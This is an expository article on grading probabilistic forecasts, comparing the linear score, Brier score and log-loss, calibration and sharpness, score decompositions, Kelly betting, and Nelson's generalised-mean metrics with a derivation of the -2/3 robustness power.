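# Scoring probabilistic predictions so that calibration is rewarded and catastrophic errors are penalised

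## What does it mean to grade a probability, and what counts as a catastrophic error?

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to something that may or may not happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 3% chance that a borrower defaults. Weather services, epidemiologists, flood agencies and banks issue such forecasts, as do many machine-learning systems, including the language models that researchers now test on questions about future events. People who act on these forecasts need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. Meteorologists, who developed much of the method, call this forecast verification. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, after whom the widely used Brier score is named, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the subject had been controversial for more than half a century.

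### One forecast, one outcome

If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of rain and it rains, that one day cannot show whether the forecast was wrong, because a 25% chance leaves room for rain. Foster and Vohra (2011) start from this case in *Calibration*. A dry day would not have proved the forecast right either, since it is also consistent with a forecast of 5% or 40%. Workshop slides from ECMWF (2007), the European weather-forecasting centre, allow one exception, a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%, which a single outcome can prove wrong. Judging any other probability takes many cases. If the forecaster said 25% on 200 different days, that was a good forecast if it rained on about 50 of them, but not if it rained on 120.

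Evaluators grade every forecast and average the grades. One day's grade is mostly luck, because a forecast of a 25% chance of rain earns a poor mark on a wet day and a good mark on a dry one. Over many days the luck tends to cancel, though slowly when the events are rare. The average also depends on which days it includes. A forecaster in a desert will get better marks than one in Scotland without being more skilful. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations.

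### Scoring rules and honest reporting

A scoring rule is a function that grades a prediction by taking the stated probability and the actual outcome and returning a number. That number can be a reward, where higher is better, or a penalty, where lower is better. The two most common scoring rules in this field, log-loss and the Brier score, are penalties. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1.

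Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can only work out what grade to expect. Say she believes the chance of rain is q and she states p. Her expected score is

q × (score for stating p if it rains) + (1 − q) × (score for stating p if it stays dry).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every q, no stated p gives a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other p gives a worse one. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) summarises the idea as "honesty is the best policy."

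Brier complained that verification schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", predicting whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits him as the first to look for a rule that dishonest forecasters could not exploit, and credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

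Propriety matters even for a neural network, which does not hedge on purpose, because its developers keep whichever version scores best. Under an improper rule, that version's probabilities can be systematically wrong.

The linear score shows how this goes wrong. It is probably the first rule most people would think of, and it looks fair. The score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry.

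A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she says 70%, and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 if she says 100%. She therefore does better by claiming a certainty she does not have. The table gives her expected score for several stated probabilities, with the Brier score alongside.

| She states | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
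|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.58 | **0.21** |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | **0.70** | 0.30 |

This happens because her expected linear score, (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one of its ends. She maximises it by stating 100% whenever her belief is above 50%, and 0% whenever it is below. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, derive the same result for two measures used in machine learning, the mean probability rate and the mean absolute error. For a yes/no event, both are equivalent to the linear score with its scale reversed, so that lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery class the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

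The effect of the forecaster's exaggeration on her record matters more here than the lost honesty. If she follows the linear score's incentive and reports 100% on ten occasions when she believes 70%, then on about three of them something happens that she had called impossible. Compared with an honest report, she loses 0.3 on each of these and gains 0.3 on each of the other seven. Her average score rises, even though she has turned ordinary uncertainty into repeated errors of the worst kind a forecaster can make.

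### Why calibration is not enough

Evaluators can also assess forecasts in groups instead of grading each one. They take all the days on which the forecaster gave a probability of rain close to 70% and count how often it rained. She is calibrated if it rained on about 70% of those days and her other stated probabilities also roughly match the observed frequencies. In practice, evaluators sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the stated probabilities with the observed frequency in each bin.

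Many forecasters fail this test badly. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who reviewed ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

Passing the calibration test, however, shows much less than failing it. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning for years will be calibrated, but she will be almost no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella today. The 30% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which anyone can find in past weather records.

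Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give a neater version in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, building on a point they credit to Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one of them will become pope. The test set has one question for each cardinal, on whether he will be chosen.

- The first forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. All her forecasts fall in one bin, which holds one success in a hundred. Her calibration is perfect.
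- The second forecaster knows something about the Church. She gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom does become pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her 10% bin has one success in five, or 20%, and her 0.5% bin has none. Her calibration is worse.

The second set of forecasts is plainly the more useful one, and proper scoring rules do favour it. Over the hundred questions the first forecaster's log-loss works out at about 0.056 and the second's at about 0.032; the Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0085. (Lower is better for both.)

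The example makes calibration look slightly worse than it is. A bin of five questions can have an observed frequency of 0%, 20% or 40%, but never 10%, so part of the second forecaster's poor calibration score comes from the bin being so small. Over many conclaves in which a front-runner won about half the time, she would look calibrated too, but the two forecasters would then tie, and calibration would still give no reason to prefer the one who knew something.

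A more radical objection comes from Foster and Vohra, who prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, provided she may randomise her forecasts. The proof sets up a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the weather. If she knew the odds by which the opponent picks each day, she could keep her calibration error small by forecasting those odds, rounded to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that some randomised way of forecasting keeps the error small even when she doesn't know the odds. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, although the result concerns long sequences and forecasters who set out to pass the test, so it doesn't show that calibrated forecasters are usually frauds.

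The always-30% forecaster lacks what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of what then happens. They describe the goal of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Strictly proper scoring rules reward both. Brier illustrated this with ten actual rain forecasts from a period when it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 under his rule, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. His original rule adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used above. He also observed that forecasts near 0% and 100% are generally the most useful.

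### The catastrophic error

Forecasters can also be most badly wrong at the extremes. A catastrophic error occurs when a forecaster gives a probability close to zero to the outcome that occurs. Giving 99% to an event that doesn't happen is the same mistake, since it leaves 1% for what did happen. In the most extreme case, the probability is exactly zero, which Brier described as the worst possible forecast because the forecaster was certain of something that did not happen.

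Before the 2016 US presidential election, Sam Wang's forecasting site, the Princeton Election Consortium, put Donald Trump's chance of winning at about 1%, according to *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016), a post on Stitch Fix's data-science blog. Wang evidently believed his forecast, since he promised to eat a bug if Trump won more than 240 electoral votes, and he kept the promise. Nate Silver's model gave Trump a chance of about 30%, and Silver told a journalist, in an exchange reproduced by Big Think, that he regarded this as "a highly successful application of modeling". Both models favoured Hillary Clinton, but Silver's gave the actual result about thirty times the probability that Wang's did, and it seems wrong for a grade to treat the two forecasts alike.

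Wang's 1% was also not necessarily a blunder. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% on a thousand occasions will see about ten of those events occur, and each of the ten will fit the definition of a catastrophic error. Nor does a low number always reflect overconfidence. The forecaster who gave every cardinal 1% gave 1% to the man who became pope, but only because they had no idea which of a hundred candidates would win. Treating every such case as proof of incompetence would discourage forecasters from ever saying 1%, even when it is the true probability, but ignoring these cases would mean not penalising a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 10%.

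Two hypothetical models forecast the same hundred questions. Model A gives 95% to the actual outcome on ninety-nine of them and 0.01% on the last. Model B gives 80% to the actual outcome every time. A would be the better guide for someone placing small, equal bets on all hundred questions, but B would be much better for someone whose hundredth question was whether a dam would hold. The choice of metric determines how much one catastrophic error weighs against many good forecasts, and therefore which model ranks higher, so an evaluator who picks a metric out of habit makes that judgement without noticing.

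Percentage correct does not distinguish Wang's 1% from Silver's 30%, because it only checks whether the stated probability fell on the right side of 50%, and both count as one miss. It is also proper but not strictly proper, as Brehmer and Gneiting note, so a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same grade whether she states 51%, 70% or 100%.

Requiring strict propriety removes that defect but does not settle how heavily to penalise a catastrophic error. The log-loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, yet the Brier score penalises a single yes/no forecast by at most 1, while the log-loss penalty has no upper limit.

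## How do the log-loss and the Brier score punish the same error?

Suppose a forecaster states a probability p that something will happen, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two penalties are

Brier score = (p − y)²

log-loss = −ln(p) if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0.

Some questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of several candidates will win an election. The forecaster then gives each candidate j a probability p_j, and the probabilities add up to 1. If candidate i wins, the penalties are

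Brier score = (1 − p_i)² + the sum of p_j² over all the losers j

log-loss = −ln(p_i).

The many-outcome form is Brier's original, and it scores yes/no questions from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Both scales are still in use, so a 50% forecast can score either 0.25 or 0.50. The yes/no figures below use the 0-to-1 scale.

The log-loss goes back at least to I. J. Good's paper *Rational Decisions* (1952). Meteorologists also call it the ignorance score, and machine-learning researchers call it cross-entropy. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a model's total log-loss over many questions is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened. The model with the lowest total log-loss is therefore the one that gave the observed outcomes the highest joint probability. Statisticians call choosing a model this way maximum likelihood, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe it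 as the most popular method of estimating probability distributions.

### What a catastrophic error costs

The table shows both penalties as the probability given to the actual outcome falls. The last two columns divide each penalty by the same rule's penalty for a 50% forecast. Some rescaling of this kind is needed to compare the rules, because multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant does not change how it ranks forecasts.

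| Probability given to what happened | Log-loss | Brier score | Log-loss, in 50% forecasts | Brier score, in 50% forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 4 |

Relative to their values for a coin-flip forecast, the log-loss and the Brier score penalise an error almost equally until the probability given to the actual outcome falls to about 10%. Below that, the log-loss rises by 2.303 each time the probability is divided by ten, without limit. The Brier score rises little further and never exceeds four times its coin-flip value.

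Before the 2016 election, Silver gave Trump a 30% chance of winning and Wang gave him 1%. Wang's penalty is twice Silver's under the Brier score (0.98 against 0.49) and nearly four times Silver's under the log-loss (4.61 against 1.20). If Wang had said 0.01%, his Brier score would have barely moved, from 0.980 to 0.9998, while his log-loss would have doubled to 9.21. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) therefore recommends the log-loss to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

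A model can make one very bad miss and still win under the log-loss, even though the penalty has no limit. In the previous section's example, Model A gave only 0.01% to the actual outcome of the last of a hundred questions, yet its average log-loss is 0.143, better than the steadier Model B's 0.223. That last probability would have to drop below about one in 31 million for B to win. Under the Brier score, where A has 0.012 and B has 0.040, B could not win however low the probability went. If it were exactly zero, A's average log-loss would be infinite and no number of good forecasts could bring it back down, which is why many evaluators set a minimum probability for scoring.

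### Why both rules reward honesty

As before, q is the true chance of the event and p is what the forecaster states. Her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= q − 2qp + qp² + p² − qp²

= p² − 2qp + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Reporting q is therefore the unique best forecast, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

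For the log-loss the expected penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative while p is below q and positive once p is above it, so the expected penalty falls until p reaches q and rises afterwards. The minimum is again at p = q and nowhere else. (If q is exactly 0 or 1, only one of the two terms remains, and the best report is 0 or 1 accordingly.)

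If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected Brier score has slope 2(p − q) in p. The expected log-loss has the same slope divided by 2p(1 − p), so it is 2 times as steep at p = 0.5 and about 50 times as steep at p = 0.01. Both expected scores are lowest at p = q, but the log-loss is much steeper when p is near 0 or 1.

With many outcomes the Brier calculation goes through for each outcome separately, and adding the results gives an expected penalty of Σ(p_j − q_j)² plus a term that doesn't depend on the report. For the log-loss, the cost of reporting p_1, p_2, … when the truth is q_1, q_2, … is

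Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j).

The expected extra log-loss, Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j), is never negative because ln(x) is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Over the outcomes that can really happen, Σ q_j ln(p_j / q_j) is therefore at most Σ(p_j − q_j), which cannot exceed zero because the q_j add up to 1 and the p_j to no more than 1. Flipping the sign shows that the extra loss is at least zero, and it is zero only when every p_j equals q_j.

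### The price of a wrong probability

The proofs also give the excess loss, which is how much worse a forecaster should expect to do by stating p when the truth is q. For a yes/no question it is

Brier score: (p − q)²

log-loss: q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The second expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the squared difference, it is not symmetric, so swapping the truth and the report can change its value. Neyman points out that the excess loss is what a forecaster loses by lying or by being honestly mistaken. It is also the value to her, measured in score, of information that moves her belief from p to q.

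| True chance | Stated | Excess Brier score | Excess log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |

In each of the first two rows the forecaster is off by nine percentage points, so the Brier score penalises her equally. The log-loss penalises her almost nine times as much for saying 1% when the truth is 10% as for saying 41% for a fair coin. In the third row she says 0.1% when the truth is 1%. Her Brier penalty is a hundredth of that in either of the first two rows, but her log-loss penalty is nearly as large as for the fair coin.

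Whether that is right depends on what the forecast is for. For someone who pays a fixed price per percentage point of error, a nine-point error costs the same anywhere on the probability scale. But an insurer that sets premiums for a 0.1% risk when the risk is really 1% will collect a tenth of what it has to pay out.

A graph also shows where the unlimited penalty comes from. It uses a theorem that Neyman credits to the mathematician Leonard Savage, and it flips Neyman's picture, which is drawn for rewards, upside down to show penalties. An honest forecaster's expected penalty, plotted against the true chance q, is a hump that peaks at q = 0.5 for both scores. For the Brier score the curve is q(1 − q), and for the log-loss it is the Shannon entropy, −q ln(q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). If the report stays fixed at p while q varies, the expected penalty is a straight line that touches the hump at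 p and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the hump is the excess loss, and the line's height at q = 1 is the penalty if the event happens.

The Brier hump has a slope of 1 at q = 0, so its tangent there rises only to 1 at q = 1. The entropy hump is vertical at q = 0, so as p approaches zero, the tangent at p steepens and its height at q = 1 grows without limit. Any hump that bends downwards throughout gives a strictly proper scoring rule in this way, so strict propriety alone doesn't limit how mild or severe the worst penalty can be.

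### Splitting the score into calibration and knowledge

These formulas need the true chance, which nobody knows outside of textbook examples. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to get something similar from the record alone. Put all the forecasts with the same stated probability in one group. Group k has the stated probability p_k, and the event happened in a fraction f_k of its cases. Let b be the base rate over all forecasts. Then

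Brier score = average of (p_k − f_k)² − average of (f_k − b)² + b(1 − b),

where each group counts in proportion to its size.

Within one group, the algebra of the propriety proof applies with f_k in place of q, so the group's average penalty is (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Because the f_k average to b, the average of f_k(1 − f_k) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f_k − b)².

Murphy calls the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution is how far the groups differ from the base rate. A high value is good, so the term has a minus sign. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it. Waghmare and Ziegel use the clearer names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

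In Brier's example of ten days of rain forecasts, forecasting 20% every day would have scored 0.44 on his doubled scale, 0.02 worse than forecasting 30%, the observed frequency. Both constant forecasts have zero resolution because they don't distinguish one day from another. The 0.02 difference comes entirely from the reliability term, 2 × (0.2 − 0.3)².

A larger example illustrates all three terms. It rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30% every day. A second has a useful instrument. With it, she says 60% on 80 days, and it rains on 48 of them. She says 10% on the other 120, and it rains on 12. A third has the same instrument but exaggerates, saying 90% on the 80 days and 1% on the other 120.

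| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 | 0.464 |
| 90% or 1% | 0.041 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.675 |

The instrument improves the Brier score by 0.06, but the third forecaster loses about two thirds of that improvement by exaggerating. The Brier score rewards calibration, so she could recover the full 0.041 without learning anything new about the weather, by saying 60% whenever she is inclined to say 90% and 10% whenever she is inclined to say 1%.

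*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score decomposes in the same way as the Brier score. The log-loss therefore has its own reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms, with Kullback-Leibler divergences in place of squared differences. For the third forecaster, these terms are 0.211, 0.147 and 0.611. Her reliability penalty now exceeds her resolution, so she scores worse than the forecaster who says 30% every day. The days when she said 10%, which was too low, account for about 12% of her reliability penalty under the Brier score and about 41% under the log-loss.

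The split can be uninformative for a neural network, which may never output the same probability twice. Every group then contains one case, and every f_k is 0 or 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel, so reliability equals the whole score. Evaluators avoid this by grouping forecasts into bins. But forecasts within a bin differ, so the three terms no longer add up exactly to the score, and small bins exaggerate the miscalibration, as they did for the cardinals.

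### Only the log-loss ignores what didn't happen

On a yes/no question, the probability of one answer fixes the other, but with three or more outcomes a forecaster can spread the remaining probability in different ways. The spread affects the Brier score but not the log-loss. Suppose two forecasters each gave the winner of a three-way election 50%. The first put the remaining 50% on one rival, and the second put 25% on each. Both have a log-loss of 0.693, but on the many-outcome scale their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.375, because the Brier score penalises confidence in a single wrong candidate. This effect can outweigh the probability given to the winner. A forecaster who gave the winner 48% and each rival 26% gets a Brier score of 0.406, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.50.

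A scoring rule that depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome is local. With three or more outcomes, the log-loss is in essence the only proper local rule, a result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to José Bernardo in 1979. The argument is short if the penalty is a smooth function f of the winner's probability, the same for every outcome:

1. Moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 changes the expected penalty in proportion to q_2 f′(p_2) − q_1 f′(p_1), where f′ is the slope of f.
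2. If the rule is proper, an honest report must already be the best one, so this change must be zero when p = q. That means q_1 f′(q_1) = q_2 f′(q_2).
3. With a third outcome to take up the remainder, q_1 and q_2 can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. So x f′(x) must have the same value for every x between 0 and 1.
4. Hence f′(x) = −c/x for some constant c, and f(x) = −c ln(x) plus another constant.

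With just two outcomes, step 3 fails. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the condition only links x with 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it, including the Brier penalty (1 − x)².

Bernardo thought locality was a virtue because he believed a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate". Atmospheric scientists have instead wanted a rule that gives credit for near misses, so that a forecaster who expected 21 degrees when it was 22 does better than one who expected 35. Neither the log-loss nor the Brier score does this. The Brier score depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability, but it treats all wrong answers as equally wrong.

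### The log-loss as a gambler's growth rate

Locality comes naturally in gambling, because a gambler loses the money she staked on the losing outcomes however she divided it among them. Suppose a bookmaker takes no margin and sets his odds from his own probabilities r_1, r_2, …, so that one pound on outcome i returns 1/r_i pounds if i happens. A gambler bets her entire wealth, staking a fraction p_i on each outcome i, where p_i is her own probability for it. If outcome i happens, her wealth is multiplied by p_i / r_i.

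Over many rounds these factors multiply. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

average growth of ln(wealth) per round = bookmaker's log-loss − gambler's log-loss.

A gambler therefore gets richer exactly when her log-loss is lower than the bookmaker's, and the difference is her rate of growth. She maximises her expected growth rate by staking her money in proportion to the true probabilities, whatever the odds, a strategy known as Kelly betting. This works because she can't control the bookmaker's log-loss, and the propriety proof shows that the true probabilities minimise her own expected log-loss. If she bets on wrong probabilities, her expected growth rate falls by the expected excess log-loss.

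If the bookmaker in the rain example offers odds based on 30% every day, the forecaster who says 60% or 10% grows her money at a logarithmic rate of 0.611 − 0.464 = 0.147 a day, or about 16%. The one who says 90% or 1% loses about 6% a day, although she has the same instrument and the bookmaker has none. After 200 days her £10,000 has become about two pence. If she had said 0% instead of 1%, she would have lost everything on the first of those days when it rained and had nothing left to stake, which corresponds to the log-loss's infinite penalty.

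The Brier score has a betting reading too, with stakes that do not compound. Rearranging the difference between the bookmaker's Brier score and the gambler's gives

(r − y)² − (p − y)² = 2(p − r) × (y − (p + r)/2).

The right-hand side is the profit from buying 2(p − r) tickets, each of which pays 1 if it rains, at a price halfway between the two probabilities. If p is below r, she sells tickets instead. The gambler bets more the further her probability is from the bookmaker's, but she can never lose more than 1 on a question, and a loss one day doesn't reduce her stake the next. The exaggerating forecaster therefore makes money against the bookmaker, about 0.019 a day. All of it comes from the days when she says 1%. It rains on fewer of those days than the bookmaker's 30%, and her bets are small enough that her losses on the twelve rainy ones don't wipe out her gains.

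## What do generalised means of probabilities measure, and why the power −2/3?

Few people could say whether a log-loss of 0.464 is good. That was the score of the rain forecaster who says 60% or 10%, and undoing the logarithm turns it into something easier to judge. If p_1, …, p_N are the probabilities she gave to what happened on each of N days, then

exp(−log-loss) = exp((ln(p_1) + … + ln(p_N)) / N) = (p_1 × … × p_N)^(1/N).

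The right-hand side is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which is about 0.63 for her, 0.54 for the forecaster who says 30% every day, and 0.51 for the one who exaggerates to 90% or 1%. The geometric mean ranks forecasters exactly as the log-loss does, except that higher is better. Dividing 0.629 by 0.543 gives 1.16, which is the 16% a day that the honest forecaster earns against the bookmaker.

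The inverse of the geometric mean is the perplexity. Someone who always divides her probability evenly among N outcomes has a perplexity of N. The honest forecaster's perplexity of 1.59 therefore means that she is about as uncertain as she would be with 1.59 equally likely outcomes. A forecaster who said 50% every day would have a perplexity of 2, and the exaggerating forecaster has 1.96.

Kenric Nelson's *Reduced perplexity* (2016) argues that evaluators should report forecasts on this probability scale. Nelson thinks the logarithm has obscured the fact that the natural average of a set of probabilities is their geometric mean. He offers a proof in *Assessing Probabilistic Inference by Comparing the Generalized Mean* (2017). The probability that N independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities. If an average is a total shared out equally, the average probability must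 be the Nth root of that product, which is the geometric mean.

This proof relies mostly on the definition of an average. The arithmetic mean can also be interpreted. If the forecaster had to name one outcome for each question and drew it at random according to her own probabilities, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities she gave to the actual outcomes would be the share of questions she should expect to get right. Nelson proposes reporting the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean above it and, below it, another mean that reacts more strongly to probabilities near zero.

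### A family of averages

All three belong to one family. The generalised mean with power r is

M_r = ((p_1^r + … + p_N^r) / N)^(1/r).

With r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with r = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The formula would divide by zero at r = 0, but it has a limit there. When r is close to 0, p^r is close to 1 + r ln(p), so M_r is close to (1 + r × the average of ln(p))^(1/r), which tends to exp(the average of ln(p)), the geometric mean again. As r falls, low probabilities count for more, so the mean falls too unless all the probabilities are equal. For very large negative r, it approaches the smallest probability in the set.

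Nelson picks out three members of the family:

- r = 1 gives the decisiveness.
- r = 0 gives what he calls the accuracy. "Geometric accuracy" is a safer name, because most people take "accuracy" to mean the percentage of correct answers.
- r = −2/3 gives the robustness metric.

Suppose a model gave the actual outcomes of five events probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 5%. The decisiveness is the average of these, 3.05/5 = 0.61. Their product is 0.01512, and its fifth root, the geometric accuracy, is 0.43. Raising each probability to the power −2/3 gives 1.07, 1.16, 1.27, 1.41 and 7.37, so the 5% forecast contributes 60% of the total. The average of these five values is 2.455, and raising that to the power −3/2 gives a robustness metric of 0.26.

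| Probabilities given to what happened | Decisiveness | Geometric accuracy | Robustness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 5% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% five times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lowering the last forecast from 5% to 0.1% barely touches the decisiveness. It halves the geometric accuracy and divides the robustness metric by 25.

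The robustness metric can never exceed p × N^(3/2), where p is any one of the N probabilities. It is close to this bound when p is far smaller than the rest, because p's term then dominates the sum. With five questions N^(3/2) is about 11, so a single 0.1% caps the metric at 0.011. With a hundred questions it is 1,000. Model A in the earlier example gave 0.01% to one of its hundred actual outcomes, so its robustness metric cannot exceed 0.1, and is in fact 0.074. Model B, which gave 80% every time, has 0.80. A still beats B on geometric accuracy, by 0.87 to 0.80, as it did under the log-loss.

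The name "robustness metric" can mislead statisticians, who call an average robust if a few extreme cases hardly move it. By that standard, this metric is the least robust of the three. Nelson knows this, but he is referring to the robustness of the forecasting system, which he considers more important to test. He wants a metric that drops sharply when the system has a weakness.

He also describes the decisiveness and robustness metrics as error bars around the geometric accuracy. They show how much the probabilities vary from question to question, so unlike error bars in the usual sense, they do not narrow as the number of questions grows.

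### Reading r as an attitude to risk

Each power corresponds to a penalty on a single forecast, (1 − p^r)/r, which Nelson multiplies by a constant that doesn't affect rankings and calls a generalised surprisal. With r = 1 the penalty is 1 − p, so the decisiveness is the average linear score, under which the forecaster scored best by claiming 100% when she believed 70%. As r approaches 0 the penalty becomes the log-loss, −ln(p). With r = −2/3 it is 1.5 × (p^(−2/3) − 1), which rises much faster as p falls. If an event happens, a 1% forecast is penalised 6.6 times as much as a 50% forecast under the log-loss and 35 times as much under the −2/3 penalty. For a 0.1% forecast the ratios are 10 and 169. Nelson acknowledges that only the log-loss in this family is proper.

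He calls positive powers risk-seeking and negative ones risk-averse, because the risk is of being surprised. Economists use the same functions to describe people's attitudes to gambles over money. Their coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − r, which is 0 for the decisiveness, 1 for the geometric accuracy and 5/3 for the robustness metric. If a lottery paid one of the five probabilities in the example, drawn at random, as a sum of money, someone with a risk aversion of 5/3 would swap it for a sure 0.26, which is the robustness metric.

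The full curve of M_r against r is the risk profile. Nelson, Scannell and Landau (2011) plotted the first risk profiles in *A Risk Profile for Information Fusion Algorithms*, which deals with combining the outputs of several classifiers for the same object. They used 2,000 handwritten digits from Dutch utility maps, half for training and half for testing. Six classifiers each used a different set of features, such as pixel averages or the profile of the shape. The best misclassified 26 digits and the worst 327.

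Naive Bayes combines the six sets of probabilities by multiplying them, which treats them as independent. All six are based on the same digit, so the method counts much of the evidence several times and produces probabilities close to 0 or 1. Its risk profile is almost perfect at large positive powers but collapses near r = −0.2. The geometric mean of the six does better than naive Bayes or a plain average at r = 0, and it still does well at r = −0.5.

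In their 2011 paper, Nelson, Scannell and Landau used r = 0.5 as the decisive point and r = −0.5 as the robust point, not −2/3. They offered these values as an example, partly because the penalty at 0.5 resembles the Brier score.

### Where −2/3 comes from

The later choice comes from statistical physics. In 1988 the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed a generalised form of entropy for systems whose parts influence one another so strongly that extreme values are much commoner than a bell curve allows. Nelson recasts that theory around a number κ, which he calls the nonlinear statistical coupling. It sets the shape of a family of distributions:

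- At κ = 0 the distribution is the ordinary bell curve, or Gaussian.
- For κ above 0 it has heavy tails, which means that extreme values are more likely. It is then Student's t, a distribution that statisticians use for small samples, with 1/κ degrees of freedom.
- For κ below 0 it has compact support, which means that it drops to exactly zero at some finite distance from the centre.

A generalised entropy, converted back from logarithms to probabilities, turns out to be a generalised mean. The power of that mean depends on κ through

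r = −ακ / (1 + dκ),

where α is the power of x inside the distribution (2 for a bell curve, which involves x²) and d is the number of dimensions. Nelson then uses a transformation that pairs each heavy-tailed distribution with one of compact support:

κ → −κ / (1 + dκ).

He takes the decisiveness, r = 1, as given and looks for its partner, setting α = 2 and d = 1.

1. Solve 1 = −2κ/(1 + κ). This gives 1 + κ = −2κ, so κ = −1/3.
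2. Apply the transformation. The partner is (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2.
3. Convert back to a power: r = −2 × (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = −2/3.

The decisiveness metric corresponds to κ = −1/3, where the density is proportional to 1 − x²/(3σ²) and σ sets its width. This curve is an upside-down parabola cut off where it reaches zero, so a model of this shape assigns zero probability to anything beyond that point. The robustness metric corresponds to κ = 1/2, which gives Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Extreme values are routine under this distribution, and its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite.

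This derivation does not consider the harm caused by missing an event. The value −2/3 comes from a symmetry within generalised entropy theory and the choices α = 2 and d = 1. The same three steps with general α and d give −α/(α + d) as the partner of r = 1, so the power depends on those choices. The table applies this to the second row of the earlier example, where the model gave probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 0.1%.

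| α | d | Partner of r = 1 | Generalised mean of the five forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −2/3 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | −1/2 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 2 | −1/2 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 10 | −1/6 | 0.098 |

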